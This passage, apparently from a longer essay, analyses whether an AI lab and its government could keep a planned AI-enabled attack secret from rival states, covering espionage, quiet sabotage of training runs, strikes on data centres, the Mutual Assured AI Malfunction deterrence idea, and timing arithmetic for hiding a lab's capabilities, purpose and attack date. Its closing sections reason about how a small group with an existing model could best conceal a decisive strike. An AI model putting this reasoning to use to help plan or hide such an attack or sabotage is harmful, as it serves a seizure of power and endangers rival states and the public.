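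Three companies and several parts of the government had therefore kept an alarming capability out of the press for between three and six months, long enough to plan and carry out the March attack. But within a week of the first report, newspapers were reporting even the options that officials were still considering.

The NSA itself gave away part of the secret when, sooner than the companies expected, it publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption. People needed the warning to protect themselves, but it also revealed to every foreign government that something had changed. A lab that asked banks and power companies to prepare for retaliation in March would have the same problem.

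China's silence during those months doesn't show that it knew nothing. If it had a source in one of the labs or agencies, it would have had good reason to stay silent.

### Whether rivals will watch and sabotage

Some strategists expect rival states to routinely learn a lab's intentions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power will allow another to gain overwhelming AI superiority. The leading state could use a vastly more powerful AI to dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger them all. The others therefore have reason to disable the project before it is finished, and each state, knowing this, will hesitate to seek such superiority. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

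A rival state's possible responses begin with espionage. Once the state knows what to target, it can have insiders tamper with training data, or have hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so this kind of sabotage is hard to recognise. If it fails, the state can openly attack the data centre's cooling or power and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying data centres would take three to five times as long as normal construction and would still leave them exposed to insiders and hackers.

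Hendrycks and colleagues think AI companies are easy to spy on, and that at most of them a previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. They consider security against a superpower implausible because it could take years of extreme effort and would mean removing many of the foreign researchers American labs depend on. They recommend defending against terrorists and ideological insiders instead.

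The public record only partly supports the claim that rival states could learn a lab's strategic intentions. A hacker read OpenAI's staff forum, but no state is known to have done the same. Spies who exploit a flaw in Slack also get only what people type there. Executives who assume that someone is reading their messages can meet in person and leave their phones outside the room, in which case spies would need a microphone in the room or an informant.

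A rival also has to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, which is difficult because the same data centre can run chatbots one week and train a decisive model the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report whether a project was breaking agreed limits without revealing its code. But if states need inspections to know what a project is for, espionage is less reliable than the argument for deterrence requires.

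Speed is another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that automated AI research could fit ten years of progress into one. At that pace, a rival that spent six weeks confirming a report would fall behind by more than a year of ordinary progress.

Deterrence doesn't require perfect intelligence. A government that thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of being found out and sabotaged may decide against trying. But deterrence works only on people who believe they might be found out. A lab's leaders who wrongly think that only ten loyal people know their plan won't be deterred, and a rival that has heard about it from one of the ten may attack without warning. Deterrence also works best against long projects in large, visible buildings, and would do much less to prevent a surprise attack with a model that already exists.

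### What a rival has to know to react in time

A report is useful to the rival only if

warning time > time to confirm the report + time to respond

Suppose the lab's leaders decide on 1 February to attack on 15 March, and the rival hears of it on 15 February, four weeks before the attack. If the rival spends two weeks looking for a second source, it still has plenty of time to make a threat or take the lab's data centres offline, but not enough to build a comparable model. If the leaders don't choose the date until 12 March, the rival will probably still be checking the report when the attack begins.

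It needn't learn everything at once, and some parts of the plan are much harder to hide than others.

| What the lab wants to hide | How long it might stay secret | What the rival could do if it knew |
|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | Hardly at all, if it needs a large data centre | Start its own project, spy on the lab, or demand inspections |
| What the model can do | Perhaps months | Fix weaknesses and keep backups offline |
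| What the lab means to do with it | Months, if very few people know | Threaten retaliation or sabotage the lab |
| When it will act | Until the last few days, if the leaders decide late | Disconnect the targets in time |

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, and labs announce many of their largest ones. A project's existence is therefore hard to keep secret, but a rival that knows only that the project exists has little specific to respond to.

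Knowing what the model can do is much more useful to a rival than knowing what the lab intends. A rival that learned in November that the model could break into well-defended networks could copy its own most valuable files to offline storage by January, even if nobody had yet thought of attacking it in March. The attack might still do a lot of damage, but the rival could recover, so the attack would no longer be decisive. To prevent this, the lab would have to hide the model's abilities from the rival throughout training, testing and any discussions with the government. The cryptography talks suggest that the lab could do this for a few months, but that relying on secrecy for much longer would be risky.

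A lab's purpose is easier to conceal than its model's capabilities, because fewer people have to know it. But a rival that knows what the model can do may assume the lab's purpose is hostile and act on that assumption, so concealing a peaceful purpose could be as dangerous as revealing a hostile one.

The date of a planned attack is the easiest part to keep secret and often the most valuable for the rival to learn. A company that only suspects an attack can't keep its data centres offline for six months, since that would achieve what the attacker wanted. If it knew which weekend the attack was planned for, it could take them offline for just those two days.

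Some plans have no single date. A lab and its government might spend a year trying to get so far ahead that no rival could catch up. If 200 people knew the aim throughout, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an informant, the chance of at least one informant would be about 18 per cent, before counting recorders, hackers and reporters. A rival that found out halfway through would still have six months to respond, compared with two weeks for a four-week plan. A single attack by a small group with an existing model is therefore much easier to keep secret for long enough than a long race to get ahead.
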